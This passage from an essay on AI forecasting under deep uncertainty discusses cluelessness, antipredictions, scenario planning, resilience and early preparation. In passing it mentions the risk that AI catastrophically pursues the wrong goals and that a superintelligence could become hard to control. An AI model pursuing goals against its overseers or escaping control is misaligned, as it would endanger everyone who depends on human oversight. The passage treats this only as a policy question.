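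Anthony DiGiovanni has taken the worry further. His *unawareness argument*, as PhilEvents' *CFP* summarises it, is that our evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse for us to compare actions, whether we use exact calculations or informal best guesses. An essay competition in August 2026 invited replies. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 entries, and that Elliott Thornley won with an essay arguing from third options and mixtures of actions. The judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, withheld an extra prize of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. All three have written about the problem, so their verdict shows little about how good the replies were.

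The argument doesn't depend on claim B. It is about what people can justify with the evidence they have, so better evidence could in principle answer it, and sometimes a modest amount might be enough. If the donor learned that safety research had seldom sped up AI in the past, her range might rise to between 55% and 70%, and paying would be better at every probability in that range.

The same worry applies to vaccinating children, which also affects who is born and what they do for the rest of history. Anyone who cites cluelessness against planning for AI should therefore be equally doubtful about vaccines. Some philosophers accept this and conclude that total long-run effects can't guide us in either case. We would still have reasons to protect people alive now and to keep our promises, and those reasons are enough to justify a good deal of planning if superhuman machines may arrive within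 decades.

### Antipredictions

Ignorance sometimes supports a confident statement. Yudkowsky calls a statement an *antiprediction* if it sounds like a bold forecast but follows from spreading probability over many possibilities. For example, "Your lottery ticket will lose" is a confident forecast that requires no insight into the lottery.

Suppose we know almost nothing about how long some process takes, and it could be anything from a nanosecond to a century. If we spread our probability evenly over powers of ten, the chance that it takes between one and three years is only about 2.6%. We could reasonably say it almost certainly won't fall in that range, and anyone who disagreed would need evidence for that range in particular.

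People go wrong when they forget that they chose the scale. On the same scale, the chance that the process takes less than a year is about 89%. If we instead spread the probability evenly over the hundred years, that chance is 1%, though we have learned nothing new. The chance that it takes one to three years is 2% on the second scale, so the antiprediction about that range holds on both scales. The claim that the process will probably take less than a year holds only on the first, so anyone who presents it as a result of mere ignorance is making an ordinary forecast without defending it.

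People often argue that an improving artificial intelligence is unlikely to stop within the human range, because the range of possible abilities is enormous and human abilities cover a small part of it. This seems reasonable if nothing makes the human range special. A critic can answer that developers train language models largely on human writing, which might slow their progress near the human level in some skills. The critic may be wrong, but both sides are then arguing about evidence.

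### Scenarios, resilience and early preparation

In his 2005 slides, Vinge recommended working out several credible scenarios, watching for symptoms of each and taking opportunities as they arise, rather than relying on a trend or on "a single grand projection". Three of his own scenarios depended on whether the growth in computing power ended in collapse, levelled off, or continued long enough to produce superhuman minds. In a fourth, computers let governments enforce laws everywhere.

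He drew from each scenario something to do or look for. If computing power levelled off, the first signs might be enormous failed software projects and programs that kept growing while giving less in return. To prepare for a collapse, he suggested encouraging hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, since this might save civilisation even if it didn't save many lives.

This approach assumes claim A, that present models fail. Under claim B, watching for symptoms would be useless, because nobody could know what they were symptoms of. Vinge admitted that scenarios don't cover every surprise. They also don't show how much to spend on each possibility unless somebody estimates how likely it is. A detailed scenario can seem more likely than a vague one, even though each detail makes it less likely. If a scenario has five independent details, each with a 70% chance of being right, the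 chance that all five are right is 17%.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on *resilience*, acting now so that society can limit the damage from shocks it didn't foresee. They recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory accident reports and better technical defences, because these would help however AI turns out. For example, a government can have companies check orders for synthetic DNA, which helps defend against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI.

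*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) opposes *nonproliferation*, or limiting who can have powerful AI, because a single leak or a cheaper way to train models could defeat it. It estimates that such limits could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. The paper replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is unlike earlier technologies because its risks emerge in ways that even its developers don't foresee. If he is right, it is harder to know both which defences to build and which models to restrict, so the point doesn't clearly favour restrictions.

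Narayanan and Kapoor also assume something close to claim A. They compare the risk that AI will catastrophically pursue the wrong goals with an asteroid that had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. They think research could likewise show whether the AI risk is real. Meanwhile, they expect AI to spread through the economy much as earlier technologies did, unless there is specific evidence that it won't. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies.

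That disagreement affects how far we can trust resilience. Resilience works when people survive the shock and can repair the damage. It is a poor defence against a disaster that leaves nobody able to recover, which is what most worries Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their proposals, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

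MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect that we will have less time to change course. They think AI is likely to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. If twentieth-century events had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

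They accept that most of the new technologies may be ones nobody has imagined, and that new ideas are even harder to foresee. But they think people can already name some of the problems, such as new weapons, small groups seizing power, and the legal rights of digital minds. They also argue against leaving everything except AI safety to a future superintelligence, because some problems will arrive before it does, and treaties and institutions take years to build. Some bargains are also possible only before it arrives. While two countries don't know which of them will lead, each may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the later wealth to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one has won, it has no reason to share.

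Their position also depends on claim A and is incompatible with claim B, since they forecast the speed of change and the kinds of problem it will cause. They compare waiting for certainty with trying to buy home insurance after smoke has appeared under the kitchen door. The comparison supports preparing early, but nobody knows how often intelligence explosions happen, while insurers know roughly how often houses burn down. The comparison is most useful for preparations that would waste little if the explosion never comes, such as training civil servants to use AI. It is less useful for their suggestion that speeding up some research now might make later progress less abrupt, because if their model is wrong, that could bring the danger sooner.

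*Radical Optionality*, a proposal on the website of LawAI, a legal research institute, also starts from "profound uncertainty" about what AI will be able to do. It argues that governments should start building the capacity to govern the most powerful systems before they arrive, because doing so will take years. This is compatible with both resilience and early preparation, and the two camps agree on some policies despite their different forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, want more technical experts in government and worry about a few companies or officials gaining too much power. A government unsure whom to believe could start with the measures both camps support.

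It is harder to decide when to do something that helps in one future and harms in the other, such as restricting the release of powerful models. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI having taken over half the work of machine learning researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor could also use a trigger to decide when to change course. But someone has to be able to measure the trigger in time, and by May 2026 METR's longest tasks were already too short to measure the newest systems reliably.
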